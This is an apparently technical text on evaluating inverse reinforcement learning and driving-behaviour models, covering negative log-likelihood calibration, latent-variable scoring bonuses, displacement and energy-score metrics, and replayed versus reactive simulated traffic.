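The last two rows follow from arithmetic. Uniform guessing over five actions scores ln 5 = 1.609. The bottom row shows the score of a forecaster that ignores the situation and gives each action a probability equal to its overall frequency.

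SC-AIRL has the best scores of any reward-learning model in both games, as Kim and colleagues emphasise. But its NLL is worse than that of the fixed frequencies in both games, and barely better than that of uniform guessing in the crossing game. On the highway, the rule and behavioural cloning are no more accurate than always predicting "nothing", but they have a lower NLL than the fixed frequencies. This shows that they give a lane change a higher probability when one is more likely than usual, even if it never becomes the most likely action.

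### How near-zero probabilities produce an NLL of 15.67

In the crossing game, standard AIRL predicts people's actions correctly more often than the time-to-collision rule, but its negative log-likelihood (NLL) is more than 13 times as high. Its NLL of 15.67 means it gave the actions people took a geometric average probability of about one in six million.

The model's accuracy is 54.9%, and most of its loss comes from the moments it predicts wrongly. When its most probable action is correct, that action has a probability of at least 20%, because there are only five actions, so the loss is at most 1.609 nats. The loss at the other 45.1% of moments must then average about 33 to 35 nats, which corresponds to giving the player's real action a probability of around 10⁻¹⁵.

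A few actions with very low predicted probability can spoil a model's score. If a model gives 50% to each of 99 actions and 10⁻³⁰ to the hundredth, the last one doubles its average NLL from 0.69 to 1.38.

Standard AIRL scored 14.19 on its own training data and 15.27 on the test data in the one run for which the paper gives both figures, so the problem is not a failure to generalise. A more likely cause is that the training settings include only a small bonus for randomness, so training barely penalises a policy for giving a rarely used action a probability near zero.

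By contrast, the highway version of the time-to-collision rule consists of three thresholds and a table giving the probabilities of the five actions in each of eight kinds of situation. Such a table captures little about the road, but it rarely assigns a near-zero probability to an action someone actually took.

### What recalibration would change

A researcher could limit the penalty for confident mistakes by mixing each model's probabilities with a uniform distribution. With 99% of the original probability and 1% spread evenly over the five actions, every action gets at least 0.2%, and the NLL at any moment is at most 6.21 nats. Standard AIRL's NLL in the crossing game would drop from 15.67 to at most 3.7. Its accuracy would not change, because its most probable action would stay the same at every moment. Kim and colleagues don't mention a minimum probability or any recalibration of the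 finished policies.

Another option is to refit β, the rationality coefficient, on validation data. For a finished policy, this means raising every probability to the power β and rescaling the results to sum to 1. With two actions and β = 0.1, a probability of 10⁻¹² becomes 5.9%, and the loss for that action falls from 27.6 nats to 2.8. Setting β to 0 gives uniform guessing, so the best β cannot score worse than 1.609 nats on the validation data.

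Even a very crude repair removes most of the gap. Suppose we discard all of standard AIRL's probabilities except for the identity of its favourite action, give that action 54.9%, and split the remainder equally among the other four. The NLL becomes 1.31, which is better than SC-AIRL's published 1.579. The same treatment brings SC-AIRL to 1.14. SC-AIRL still wins, but by 0.17 nats instead of 14.1. (This calculation borrows the accuracies from the test data. A real recalibration would estimate them on validation data, which should change the result only slightly.)

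If adjusting β can close a gap in scores, that gap is weak evidence about what people want, since β and the scale of the reward trade off against each other. But flattening the policy to close the gap also makes it act more randomly when it generates behaviour, and one random step in front of a car can end a round. Researchers should therefore fix β before the test and use the same value for prediction and for rollouts.

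A model's held-out NLL can get much worse while its accuracy and rollout gaps barely change. Kim and colleagues trained the router for different lengths of time in the crossing game. Its held-out NLL was 1.500 when they stopped early and 2.197 after 10,000 steps, which is worse than uniform guessing. Accuracy fell only from 65.2% to 63.9%, and no measured rollout gap changed by more than 0.009. The longer training had mainly made the model too confident.

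They reported results for the 500-step router, which had an NLL of 1.579. They chose 500 steps because, among the training lengths that beat an equal average of the policies on validation data, it gave the most consistent estimates of players' foresight across training runs. That choice affected the psychological results. With the 500-step router, players whose foresight varied less between situations reported more anxiety (a correlation of −0.30, p = 0.033). With the early-stopped router, which predicted better, the correlation was −0.08 (p = 0.57).

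### Where the improvement comes from

SC-AIRL differs from standard AIRL in several ways at once, and the highway results from one training run make it possible to separate them.

| Model | NLL | Top-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AIRL | 4.385 | 0.624 |
| One policy looking 12 steps ahead | 2.692 | 0.651 |
| Four policies with equal weights | 1.534 | 0.688 |
| Four policies with fixed, fitted weights | 1.506 | 0.694 |
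| Four policies with the router | 1.442 | 0.720 |

Giving the four policies equal weights achieves 2.85 nats of the total 2.94-nat improvement. Fitting fixed weights adds about 0.03, and letting the weights depend on the situation adds the last 0.06. This last step improves the score for 40 of the 47 players.

Averaging policies improves NLL by limiting how low the probability of an observed action can fall, which has little to do with foresight. With equal weights, the average is at least a quarter of the highest probability that any of the four policies gives the action. Its NLL at any moment is therefore at most ln 4 = 1.39 nats higher than that of the best policy at that moment, and the average is near zero only when all four probabilities are. Averaging four standard AIRL policies from different training runs would give the same bound. None of the baselines is such an average, so the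 comparison can't show how much of the gain depends on the policies having different depths.

Episode-AIRL is also a weak baseline, even though it has the same number of parameters as SC-AIRL. It uses a router trained to set weights moment by moment, but keeps the weights from the first situation of a round fixed for the rest of that round. On the highway, fixed weights fitted for the purpose do much better, and even equal weights beat it. In this run, SC-AIRL leads Episode-AIRL by 0.234 nats but leads properly fitted fixed weights by only 0.064 nats.

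The rewards inferred by SC-AIRL and standard AIRL differ much less than the methods' NLL scores. Kim and colleagues compared the rewards that each method gave to all five actions in the situations each player had met. The correlation between methods was about 0.75 in the crossing game and 0.86 on the highway. Rewards from two training runs of SC-AIRL correlated at 0.80 and 0.87, so changing the method altered the reward only slightly more than repeating the training did. Most of the difference in NLL therefore seems to come from the policies built on the rewards.

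### When good predictors get run over

Kim and colleagues also had each model play the held-out maps by itself, 200 times per player. The players crossed successfully in 51.9% of their held-out rounds.

| | One-step NLL | Successful crossings |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.948 | 38.3% |
| Time-to-collision rule | 1.170 | 0.5% |
| SC-AIRL | 1.579 | 59.7% |
| Standard AIRL | 15.67 | 78.9% |

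The rule beats every reward-learning model on NLL, but a car hits the figure it controls in 99.5% of rounds. Even so, its rate for each action differs from the player's by an average of only 2.8 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for SC-AIRL and 6.6 for standard AIRL. Standard AIRL has the worst NLL in the game but crosses far more safely than the people it imitates.

Some of that skill came from a hand-written reward rather than the recordings. The AIRL models trained on both the inferred reward and a reward for the outcome of the round, which ranged from −100 for a serious collision to 100 for crossing quickly. Behavioural cloning was not trained on the outcome reward. The AIRL rollouts therefore test the inferred and hand-written rewards together.

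The average gap between a player's success rate and the model's was 0.178 for SC-AIRL, 0.188 for Episode-AIRL and 0.190 for behavioural cloning. These differences are too small to interpret because each player had only eight held-out rounds. Kim and colleagues calculate that even a model with exactly the right success rate for every player would have an average gap of 0.122.

On the highway, players overtook every car in 14.6% of held-out rounds. A model that never overtook every car would have a gap of 0.146, which is the rule's score. Behavioural cloning scored 0.141, standard AIRL 0.123 and SC-AIRL 0.119. The gaps in crash rates were 0.163 for standard AIRL, 0.170 for SC-AIRL and 0.257 for behavioural cloning. A driver who always crashed would score 0.271. The models that predicted single actions best again crashed often when acting on their own decisions.

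### When likelihoods are not comparable

NLLs are not comparable between tasks with different numbers of available actions, such as the Arctic voyages and 4-in-a-row. The length of the time step matters as much. Suppose a driver has a 10% chance of changing lanes in any given second, and a model predicts this probability exactly. If the researcher records one decision per second, the model's expected NLL is 0.325. If the researcher records five decisions per second, each has about a 2.1% chance of being a lane change, and the expected NLL is 0.101, even though the driver and the quality of the model are the same.

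Steps can even differ in length within one game. In the crossing game, a waiting step takes 0.1 seconds and a moving step takes 0.4, so a second of waiting affects the score four times as much as a second of moving.

Models of continuous quantities, such as a car's next position, produce a probability *density*, which is a probability per metre or per kilometre. For each dimension, changing the unit from metres to kilometres multiplies the density by 1,000 and adds ln 1,000 ≈ 6.91 to its logarithm. A five-second path with ten positions per second and two coordinates per position has 100 dimensions, so the change adds 691 nats to the score even though the prediction and the path are the same. Researchers can therefore compare densities only between models that use the same units, and can't compare a density with the probability of a discrete action.

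Densities also have no upper limit. When a car is standing still, a model that predicts its position to within a millimetre scores about 4.6 nats per coordinate higher than one that predicts it to within ten centimetres. A few minutes of stationary traffic could therefore determine which model scores higher in a comparison meant to test predictions of driving.

A third difficulty arises when there are too many possible paths to add up. Some MaxEnt IRL studies, including Huang and colleagues' work on highway recordings, generate a limited number of candidate paths and divide the probability among those. Uniform guessing then has a log-likelihood of −3.40 with 30 candidates and −2.30 with 10. If 20 of the 30 candidates leave the road, a model that has learned only to stay on the road will also reach −2.30. Scores for two rewards are therefore comparable only if both face the same candidates.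 Even then, a good score is impressive only when those candidates are plausible.

### The bonus for hidden variables

In some models, people differ in a way the recordings don't show directly. For example, a driver may be hurried or patient, with a different reward for each type. Each type k has a prior probability P(k) before any of her driving is observed, and a posterior probability P(k|τ) given her whole trajectory τ.

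The correct likelihood averages over the prior: P(τ) = Σ P(k) P(τ|k). It is tempting to work out the driver's type from the trajectory first and then measure how well the model for that type explains the same trajectory. This uses the answer to make the prediction, and the size of the resulting bonus follows from Bayes' rule:

P(τ|k) = P(τ) × P(k|τ) / P(k)

Taking logarithms and averaging over the posterior gives

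Σ P(k|τ) ln P(τ|k) = ln P(τ) + Σ P(k|τ) ln [P(k|τ)/P(k)]

The last term is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (KL) from the prior to the posterior. It is never negative, and it is larger when the trajectory reveals more about the type.

Suppose the two types are equally likely and give the recorded trajectory probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1. The correct likelihood is 0.3, with a logarithm of −1.204. The types' posterior probabilities are 5/6 and 1/6, so the posterior average of the log-likelihoods is 5/6 × ln 0.5 + 1/6 × ln 0.1 = −0.961. This score is 0.243 nats higher, although the model's predictions are no better. Choosing only the better-fitting type would raise the score to −0.693.

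With K equally likely types, the bonus in the posterior average can reach ln K. That may be negligible when spread over a thousand steps, but a model that infers a new hidden variable at every step can gain it at every step. In the crossing game, such a model could have five "intentions", each of which always produces a different one of the five actions. Seeing the action reveals the intention, which gives that action a probability of 1, so the NLL would be a perfect 0 even though the model can't predict anything.

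Predicting each step from only the earlier steps fixes this problem. Suppose the trajectory above consists of two decisions. The hurried type gives them probabilities of 0.625 and 0.8, and the patient type gives them 0.5 and 0.2.

1. Before the first decision the types are equally likely, so the prediction is the average of 0.625 and 0.5, or 0.5625.
2. The first decision raises the probability of the hurried type to 5/9.
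3. The prediction for the second decision is 5/9 × 0.8 + 4/9 × 0.2 = 0.533.

The product of the two predictions is 0.3, the correct likelihood. The model may learn about the driver from earlier actions, but not from the action it is about to predict.

SC-AIRL passes this test because its router takes the situation as input, but not the action. A posterior average can be reasonable to optimise during training, and Tian, Tomizuka and Sun's *Learning human rewards by inferring their latent intelligence levels in multi-agent games* (2021) has a training objective of this form. Using it to compare models on test data is a problem.

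### Choosing the number of hidden intentions

Held-out likelihood can also help decide how many hidden variables a model needs. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hausladen, Engel and Schubert, 2026) applied it to 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people in public goods games. In each round, players decide how much of their money to put into a common pot. The game multiplies the pot and shares it equally, so a contribution helps the group but costs the contributor more than it brings back.

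They first grouped players whose contributions followed similar patterns over time. They then fitted a model in which a player has one of several intentions in each round and may switch intentions between rounds. Each intention has its own reward function. The action is the player's contribution, and the state is the average contribution of the rest of the group.

In the ten-round games, going from one intention to two improved the test log-likelihood by 0.66, more than adding any further intention did. The size of this improvement depends on the unit. If 0.66 is the gain per decision, the model with two intentions gave people's choices nearly twice as much probability as the model with one. If it is the gain per ten-round player, the probability rose by about 7% per decision, and if it is the total over all test players, the improvement is negligible.

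Hausladen and colleagues also used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra parameters. It is usually written as k ln n − 2 ln L, where k is the number of parameters, n the number of observations and L the likelihood of the data used for fitting, and lower values are better. They chose two intentions partly because going from one to two brought the "smallest increase in BIC", 75.2. By the usual convention, any increase counts against the larger model, so a single intention would be the better choice by BIC, though not by test likelihood.

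The "Switchers", 21.4% of all players, alternate between cooperative and selfish intentions. In the ten-round games, they had roughly a 50% chance of switching after each round. If the chance were exactly 50%, a player's current intention would not help predict the next one, and the model would always forecast the same equal mixture of two policies. Intentions inferred afterwards can therefore match the contributions closely without having helped to predict them. One could test whether these players really switch intentions by comparing the model's one-step predictions for them alone with those of a model that assumes a single, noisier intention.

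The grouping also needs care, because a player's group depends on all the rounds they played. If researchers fit a separate model to each group and calculate test likelihoods within the groups, the group label is a hidden variable inferred from the behaviour being scored. With six equally common groups, knowing the label in advance could raise the log-likelihood by up to ln 6 = 1.79 nats per player. The one-intention and two-intention models would both benefit, though not necessarily equally. Assigning players to groups from their first few rounds and scoring only the later ones would remove this advantage.

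## Measuring the distance between generated and recorded trajectories

Several models in the crossing game predicted single actions well but were still run over. Researchers therefore also let a model act for several seconds and measure how far it ends up from where the person went. This procedure, called a *reconstruction*, has five steps.

1. Take a moment from the held-out recordings and copy the position and speed of every car.
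2. Combine the inferred reward with the planner and generate a path for the driver from that moment on.
3. Move the other cars, either along their recorded paths or by some rule that lets them react.
4. Line up the two paths in time, so that the generated position after two seconds meets the recorded position after two seconds.
5. Measure the distance between them, and average over starting moments and then over drivers.

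Tian, Tomizuka and Sun reconstruct merging traffic in this way. Only the second step uses the reward, so the other choices can raise or lower the score without changing what the model implies about the driver's preferences.

### Common distances and what they ignore

*Average displacement error* (ADE) is the mean distance between the generated and recorded positions over all time steps. *Final displacement error* (FDE) is the distance at the last time step. The *Hausdorff distance* ignores timing and is the largest distance from any point on either path to the nearest point on the other.

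Suppose the recorded driver goes straight ahead at 20 metres per second for five seconds, and we compare positions once a second.

| Generated drive | ADE | FDE | Hausdorff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady 18 m/s in the same lane | 6.0 m | 10 m | 10 m |
| Same speed, but 3.5 m to the left from second 2 to second 4 | 2.1 m | 0 m | 3.5 m |
| Slows to 10 m/s for two seconds, then catches up at 30 m/s | 8.0 m | 0 m | 0 m |

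FDE is zero for the swerving drive and the braking drive because both end in the right place. The Hausdorff distance ignores time, so it does not detect the braking. Ignoring time can be acceptable for a ship's route across the Arctic, but not for a car with another car behind it. ADE detects all three differences and is lowest for the swerve, even if the lane to the left was occupied, because none of these distances depends on where the other cars are.

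Researchers can also count how often the model makes the same high-level decision as the person, such as yielding at a junction or changing lanes. This measure catches important errors that add only a few metres to the measured distance between trajectories. It ignores how the driver carried out the decision, so a gentle stop and an emergency stop both count as yielding. Like top-1 accuracy, it also favours models that always predict the most common decision.

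*Best-of-k error* is the distance between the recorded path and the closest of k paths generated by the model. It is meant to avoid penalizing a model for generating a sensible path that the driver happened not to take.

### Two ways round an obstacle

Suppose an obstacle stands in the middle of a wide road, and drivers pass it 3.5 metres to the left or right, equally often. We measure only their sideways position as they pass.

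Suppose recorded drivers pass an obstacle 3.5 metres to its left half the time and 3.5 metres to its right the other half. A model that drives straight at the obstacle is always 3.5 metres from the recorded driver. A model that always goes left matches the driver half the time and is 7 metres off the other half, so its mean error is also 3.5 metres. With squared errors, the model that hits the obstacle has the lower mean error, at 3.5² = 12.25 against (0 + 49)/2 = 24.5.

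The correct model, which goes left or right with equal probability, does no better. A path drawn from it at random misses by 7 metres half the time, so the model's mean error is also 3.5 metres and its mean squared error is also 24.5 square metres.

The *energy score* repairs this:

E|X − y| − 0.5 E|X − X′|

Here y is the recorded position, and X and X′ are two independent draws from the model. The first term is the mean error. The second reduces the penalty when the draws are spread out, so an uncertain prediction is penalized less if the draws reflect that uncertainty. Like the negative log-likelihood, the energy score is a proper scoring rule, so no model scores better on average than the true distribution.

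For the correct model, two draws differ by 7 metres half the time, so E|X − X′| is 3.5 and the score is 3.5 − 1.75 = 1.75. A model that always gives the same answer has no spread to subtract.

| Model | Mean error | Mean squared error | Best-of-3 error | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight at the obstacle | 3.5 | 12.25 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Always left | 3.5 | 24.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Left or right, 50% each | 3.5 | 24.5 | 0 | 1.75 |
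| Middle 98%, left 1%, right 1% | 3.5 | 12.5 | 0 | 3.43 |

The last row shows the problem with best-of-k error, which ignores the probabilities a model assigns to its trajectories. A model that lists left, middle and right gets a best-of-3 error of zero even if it hits the obstacle 98 times in 100.

Some IRL work uses only the first term of the energy score. In *Driving with Style*, Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019) inferred rewards for a Volkswagen prototype whose planner generates about 4,000 candidate paths at a time. They summed each candidate's distance from the human's path over time, discounting later moments, then averaged over candidates, weighting each by its probability under the reward. This expected distance gives no credit for spread, so it favours overconfident models. If 60% of drivers pass the obstacle on the left, the true distribution has an expected distance of 7 ×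 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 3.36 metres, while a model that always predicts left has only 2.8. The energy score correctly ranks the true distribution as better, at 1.68 against 2.8.

### How the highway study generates its paths

Huang, Wu and Lv's highway study, discussed earlier for its overlapping test windows, illustrates what goes into a displacement figure. Its recordings come from NGSIM, a public collection of vehicle positions, and cover a 640-metre stretch of US Highway 101 on one morning. Huang and colleagues tested their models on 100 vehicles, half of which changed lanes.

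They assume that a driver imagines a limited set of five-second plans, predicts the outcome of each, and chooses among them by the maximum-entropy rule. A sampler generates around 30 candidate plans by combining end speeds from 5 m/s below to 5 m/s above the current speed, in steps of 1 m/s, with up to three end positions across the road: the current one, the lane to the left and the lane to the right. Each plan is a smooth polynomial curve that starts from the car's real position, speed and acceleration and ends with zero acceleration.

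A simulated car then follows each curve, and the program adds up eight features along the way, including speed, acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), closeness to the cars ahead and behind, and the braking the plan forces on other cars. Huang and colleagues fix the penalty for collisions by hand and infer the other weights.

The "human likeness" score is the smallest final displacement error among the three most probable candidate trajectories (best-of-3 FDE). It is measured in metres, and lower is better. The comparison covers a personal reward for each driver, a single reward shared by all drivers, and two baselines. One baseline assumes constant velocity. The other combines the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for following the car ahead, with MOBIL, a lane-changing rule that accounts for how much braking the change would cause.

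| | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Personal reward | 1.572 m | 2.066 m |
| Shared reward | 2.231 m | 2.681 m |
| IDM with MOBIL | – | 4.504 m |
| Constant velocity | – | 4.986 m |

### Three guesses against one

The two baselines produce only one path each, so their figures are ordinary final errors, while the reward models are scored on the best of three paths. The effect of this difference depends on how far apart the three paths are.

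For the sampler's curves, the distance covered in T seconds is T × (start speed + end speed)/2, plus a term that depends only on the initial acceleration. With T = 5, raising the end speed by 1 m/s moves the end point forward by 2.5 metres. The end points of three neighbouring candidates in one lane are therefore spaced 2.5 metres apart.

The baselines could be given the same allowance by adding one end point 2.5 metres ahead of their prediction and one 2.5 metres behind. If their misses lie along the road and are normally distributed around zero, this would reduce the mean error of IDM with MOBIL from 4.50 to about 2.65 metres, and that of constant velocity from 4.99 to about 3.1. The shared reward scored 2.68, so its whole lead over IDM with MOBIL could come from the two extra guesses. The true reduction is probably smaller, because some of the real misses are wrong lanes, which the added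 end points would not fix. A fair comparison would score only the most probable candidate of each reward model, or give every method three guesses.

In this calculation, the personal reward would keep a lead of roughly 0.6 metres over the traffic rules, but those rules have the same settings for every driver.

The candidate grid also sets an *error floor*. A driver's real end point can lie up to 1.25 metres from the nearest candidate along the road, and if end points are spread evenly between candidates, the average gap is 0.625 metres. Sideways drift within the lane adds to this. Even the driver's true reward would therefore produce some error, so some of the 2.07-metre personal error is unavoidable with this grid. Researchers can measure the floor directly by recording the distance from the driver's end point to the nearest candidate.

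A weak baseline would be the same sampler with random reward weights, since any reward benefits from the sampler's candidates being smooth and staying in lane. Rosbach and colleagues included this baseline and found that, on their test roads, learning from random weights reduced the distance between the planner's preferred path and the human's by 73% on straight sections and 43% on curves. An engineer's hand-tuned reward was much harder to improve on. Learning that started from those weights reduced the distance by 22% on straight sections and 4% on curves.

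### Who gains from the split and the smoothing

The overlap between Huang and colleagues' training and test windows helps the personal reward more than the shared one. They fitted the shared reward to 150 windows from 20 vehicles, which included few or none of the seconds on which they tested it. The personal reward's advantage of 0.615 metres may therefore reflect the driver's preferences, or it may arise because that reward had already been fitted to the same lorry, the same gap and nearly the same manoeuvre.

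Even with this help, the personal reward's error rises by 31% from training to test, compared with 20% for the shared reward. Each vehicle crosses the recorded stretch only once, so researchers can't hold out a whole drive and still fit a personal reward. They could fit it to the first part of the drive and test it on the last part, leaving a gap of at least five seconds.

The smoothing also makes the task easier. Camera-based positions are noisy, so Huang and colleagues first smooth them over two-second windows. They then replace each human path with a polynomial that has the same start and end conditions, because the jerk of real driving hardly ever matched that of the sampler's curves. This removes noise, but it can also remove behaviour. For example, a driver might start and end a window at a steady 20 m/s but slow down in between to let someone in. The polynomial that replaces her path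 would stay at 20 m/s throughout. The reward function then does not have to account for her slowing down, although this kind of courtesy is what the researchers hope to learn about.

### Replayed and reacting traffic

When a model does something the recorded driver did not do, the recording no longer shows how the other cars would have behaved. *Replayed* traffic ignores this and moves every other car along its recorded path. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the nuPlan driving simulator, calls such cars non-reactive, and contrasts them with cars that follow the centre of their lane and adjust their speed by IDM:

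acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

The car accelerates at up to a, eases off as its speed v approaches the target speed v₀, and brakes when the gap s to the car ahead falls below the safe gap s*. The exponent δ sets how sharply it eases off.

Replay can produce collisions that would not happen in real traffic. Suppose the recorded driver overtook a lorry, and the car behind her moved up into the space she had left. If the model driver stays behind the lorry, the replayed car hits the model driver's car. A sensible decision then appears to cause a crash because it differs from the recording.

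Replay can also provide hints about what the driver did, because the other cars move as they did in the recording. A car that slowed down to let her in will slow down in the reconstruction too, whatever action the model selects.

Huang and colleagues combine replay with simulation. Nearby cars follow their recorded paths until the model driver, or a car it has held up, gets too close in front of them, and from then on IDM controls them. The study also tested pure replay, and a version in which IDM and MOBIL forecast the other cars' movements so that the reward model has no access to their recorded futures.

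| Other cars during the test | Personal reward | Shared reward |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded paths, with reactions | 2.066 m | 2.681 m |
| Recorded paths only | 2.145 m | 3.174 m |
| Forecast | 2.316 m | 2.722 m |

With pure replay, both kinds of reward fit the training data better but had a higher test error. Huang and colleagues suggest that replay makes some plans appear to end in crashes when other drivers would have made room, and that the weights then adapt to this mistake. With forecast traffic, the gap between personal and shared rewards shrinks from 0.62 to 0.41 metres. So about a third of the apparent benefit of personal rewards depends on knowing where the other cars actually went, which a driver does not know when deciding.

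Reacting traffic also introduces distortions, because cars that follow a rule don't behave exactly as human drivers do. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, scored recorded human drives in nuPlan, which awards up to 100 points for driving safely, comfortably and with good progress. The same drives earned 94 in replayed traffic but only 80 among IDM cars. The drivers had chosen their paths in response to the traffic of that day, and the same path can lead to a collision when the other cars behave differently.

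Cars that learn from recordings how to react reduce the problem. IDM cars respond only to the car directly ahead. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used learned cars in place of the IDM cars that interacted most with the test car, and left the rest on their recorded paths. With the same planner driving the test car, its collision rate was 1.45% among the learned cars and 2.33% among IDM cars.

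The choice of traffic can also change a ranking. *CaRL* (2025) reports that planners trained by imitation tend to score lower when the traffic reacts than when it is replayed. One of them, Diffusion Planner, drops from 90 in replayed traffic to 83 in reactive traffic. The paper's own planner, which learns by trial and error from a simple hand-written reward, scores 91.3 and 90.6 respectively, so the two planners are nearly equal only in replayed traffic.

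### How small errors grow

A reconstruction can also restart from the recording at short intervals. Rosbach and colleagues reset the car to the human's position after every planning cycle, so an error in one plan can't carry over to the next, as it can in a rollout. Their distances therefore show how good each plan is on its own.

If a model drives a car at 20 m/s and gets its change of heading wrong by half a degree every second, the car's distance from the recorded path depends on the direction of the errors. If they alternate between left and right, the car is about 0.5 metres off the path after five seconds and 0.9 metres after ten. If every error is to the left, the heading drifts further each second, and the car is 2.6 metres off after five seconds and 9.6 metres after ten. A researcher who checked each second separately would find the same half-degree error in both cases.

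That calculation assumes the errors stay the same size. In practice they usually grow, as they did for the cloned driver that followed the lorry too closely. Dauner and colleagues show a learned planner that picks the same lane as the human and predicts the path well from the recorded position. But after half a second of driving by itself, it starts to extrapolate its own errors, and eventually leaves the road.

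### Whether displacement error predicts driving performance

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) made the first large comparison. They trained 45 networks to steer from camera images in CARLA, a driving simulator, and compared each network's steering error on recorded drives with its success at reaching destinations in a town it had not seen. The correlation between squared steering error and success was only 0.39 in absolute value. Two networks had similar errors, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every one, typically because it mistimed a turn.

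These errors are in steering angle, not position, and Codevilla and colleagues calculated the correlations after discarding the half of the networks with the largest errors. Narrowing the range like this usually weakens a correlation, but good networks are the ones a researcher needs to tell apart. The correlation rose to 0.77 when they also measured the error on views from cameras turned 30 degrees to either side. These views resemble what a car sees after it has strayed, so they help test whether a network can recover, which an error measured only where the human drove does not.

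Dauner and colleagues tested displacement as a measure of driving quality and found that planners that matched the human's path more closely tended to drive worse. They compared nuPlan scores. One measures how closely an eight-second forecast matches the human's path in position and heading, and two others measure how well the planner drives when it is in control.

| | Match with human path | Driving, replayed traffic | Driving, reacting traffic |
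|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Open | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| PDM-Closed | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 84 | 93 | 92 |

PDM-Open is a small network whose only inputs are the car's own recent motion and the centre line of its route. It matches the human path better than any other planner in the comparison, even though it has no information about other cars. PDM-Closed tests 15 variants of IDM in a short simulation and picks the best. PDM-Hybrid uses a network to correct PDM-Closed's plan beyond the first two seconds. This correction doubles the match with the human path but does not change how the car drives, because the simulator's steering and speed control uses only the first two seconds of a plan.

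Newer studies also mostly find that the link is weak, though the size of the correlation varies. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) compared 82 models on longer CARLA routes, using a driving score that combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and other violations. Two steering measures that Codevilla and colleagues had recommended correlated with this score at only 0.22 and 0.56. Final displacement error did better than both. Aich and colleagues' own measure, which gives more weight to errors made when the model is unsure of its prediction, did best at 0.69, 0.08 higher than the best earlier measure. However, they optimised the weights inside their measure, an advantage the simpler measures lacked. The 82 models are also variants of one design, saved at different stages of training or with parts of the network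 switched off, so they provide far fewer than 82 independent tests.

Comparisons between different designs have the opposite problem, because there are few of them. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for seven planners and reported a rank correlation of −0.36 between displacement error and driving score, but the seven pairs of numbers in their table give −0.14. Both values are weak, but with seven planners a correlation must be stronger than about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so the data can't rule out a moderate link.

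They also describe work by researchers at Waymo, who found that within one family of models, prediction error and driving failures fall together in a regular way as the models get larger and train on more data. This pattern does not hold across families. That would explain why displacement error can be useful for tuning a single method but misleading when comparing IRL with behavioural cloning, which are two very different families.

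A model can also achieve a low displacement error by simply extending the car's current motion. *LaWanle* (2026) notes that the measure favours such models on nuScenes, a widely used collection of city driving. Wang and colleagues cite an extreme case in which a small network matched the best displacement scores on nuScenes using the car's own motion and no view of the road. A constant-velocity or constant-acceleration baseline is therefore essential, and turns and sudden stops should be scored separately.

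Measures that simulate the consequences of a plan do better. The NAVSIM benchmark follows a single four-second plan through replayed traffic and checks for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress. For eight planners, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between the NAVSIM score and the driving score in a full rollout. Aich and colleagues used the same kind of score in CARLA and found that it was less closely linked to the driving score than their own measure was.

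All these studies test whether a small distance from the human's path predicts safe and efficient driving, which is a different goal from finding out what the human wanted. IDM scores 38 for matching the human path partly because it takes a different lane. This may not matter to someone building a car, but it is an error if the aim is to infer a reward. If the recorded driver likes to follow the lorry closely, a model that has inferred her reward correctly will do the same and lose points for safety in the simulator.

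## Comparing overall rates and distributions of behaviour

Displacement error penalises a model for overtaking at a different moment from the recorded driver, even if it overtakes just as often. A researcher can instead generate many drives and compare their overall statistics with those of many recordings. Each drive doesn't have to be paired with a recording, but both sets should start from the same situations, because a model tested on emptier roads will brake less for that reason alone.

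### Feature-expectation error

*Feature-expectation error* is the gap between the average feature totals of generated and human behaviour. If recorded drivers brake hard an average of 0.2 times per drive and the model does so 0.5 times, the error for that feature is 0.3. Before adding errors across features, a researcher has to put them on a common scale, for example by dividing each by the feature's standard deviation. In the driving data used in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026), the standard deviations of four such totals ranged from 5.2 to 33.6, so without scaling, the feature with the largest standard deviation would dominate the sum.

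*Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) restates the theoretical basis that Abbeel and Ng gave for the measure. If the driver's reward is a weighted sum of the features, any policy that matches the driver's average feature totals earns the same average return. This holds for any weights, so a match can't show which weights the driver has.

### Why MaxEnt IRL matches averages on its training data

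With a linear reward, MaxEnt IRL gives a path τ the probability

P(τ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ)

Here f(τ) lists the path's feature totals, θ (theta) lists the weights, and Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f(τ)) over all possible paths. The average log-likelihood of the recorded paths is therefore

L(θ) = θ·f̄(human) − ln Z(θ)

where f̄ means an average of feature totals. The derivative of ln Z is the model's own average:

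∂ ln Z/∂θ = Σ f(τ) exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ) = Σ P(τ) f(τ) = f̄(model)

The gradient of the log-likelihood is f̄(human) − f̄(model), so training changes the weights until the two averages match.

Suppose each path contains at most one hard brake, and 20% of recorded paths contain one. With a weight of 0, the model brakes hard half the time. The gradient is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so training lowers the weight. The weight settles at −ln 4 = −1.386, where the model also brakes hard 20% of the time. If chance events affect the path, Snoswell and colleagues multiply each path's term by the probability of those events. That probability doesn't depend on the weights, so the gradient keeps the same form.

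A small gap on the training data therefore shows only that the fitting converged. It would appear even if the reward used features the driver never noticed. A larger gap can have several innocent causes:

- Huang and colleagues add a penalty on large weights to prevent overfitting. With a penalty of λθ² per feature, training stops where the gap equals 2λθ, so every feature with a nonzero weight keeps some error.
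- If no recorded driver ever brakes hard, the weight keeps falling and the gap shrinks without ever reaching zero.
- Snoswell and colleagues found that earlier published algorithms calculate the model's averages only approximately when actions have uncertain outcomes, so training can stop in the wrong place.

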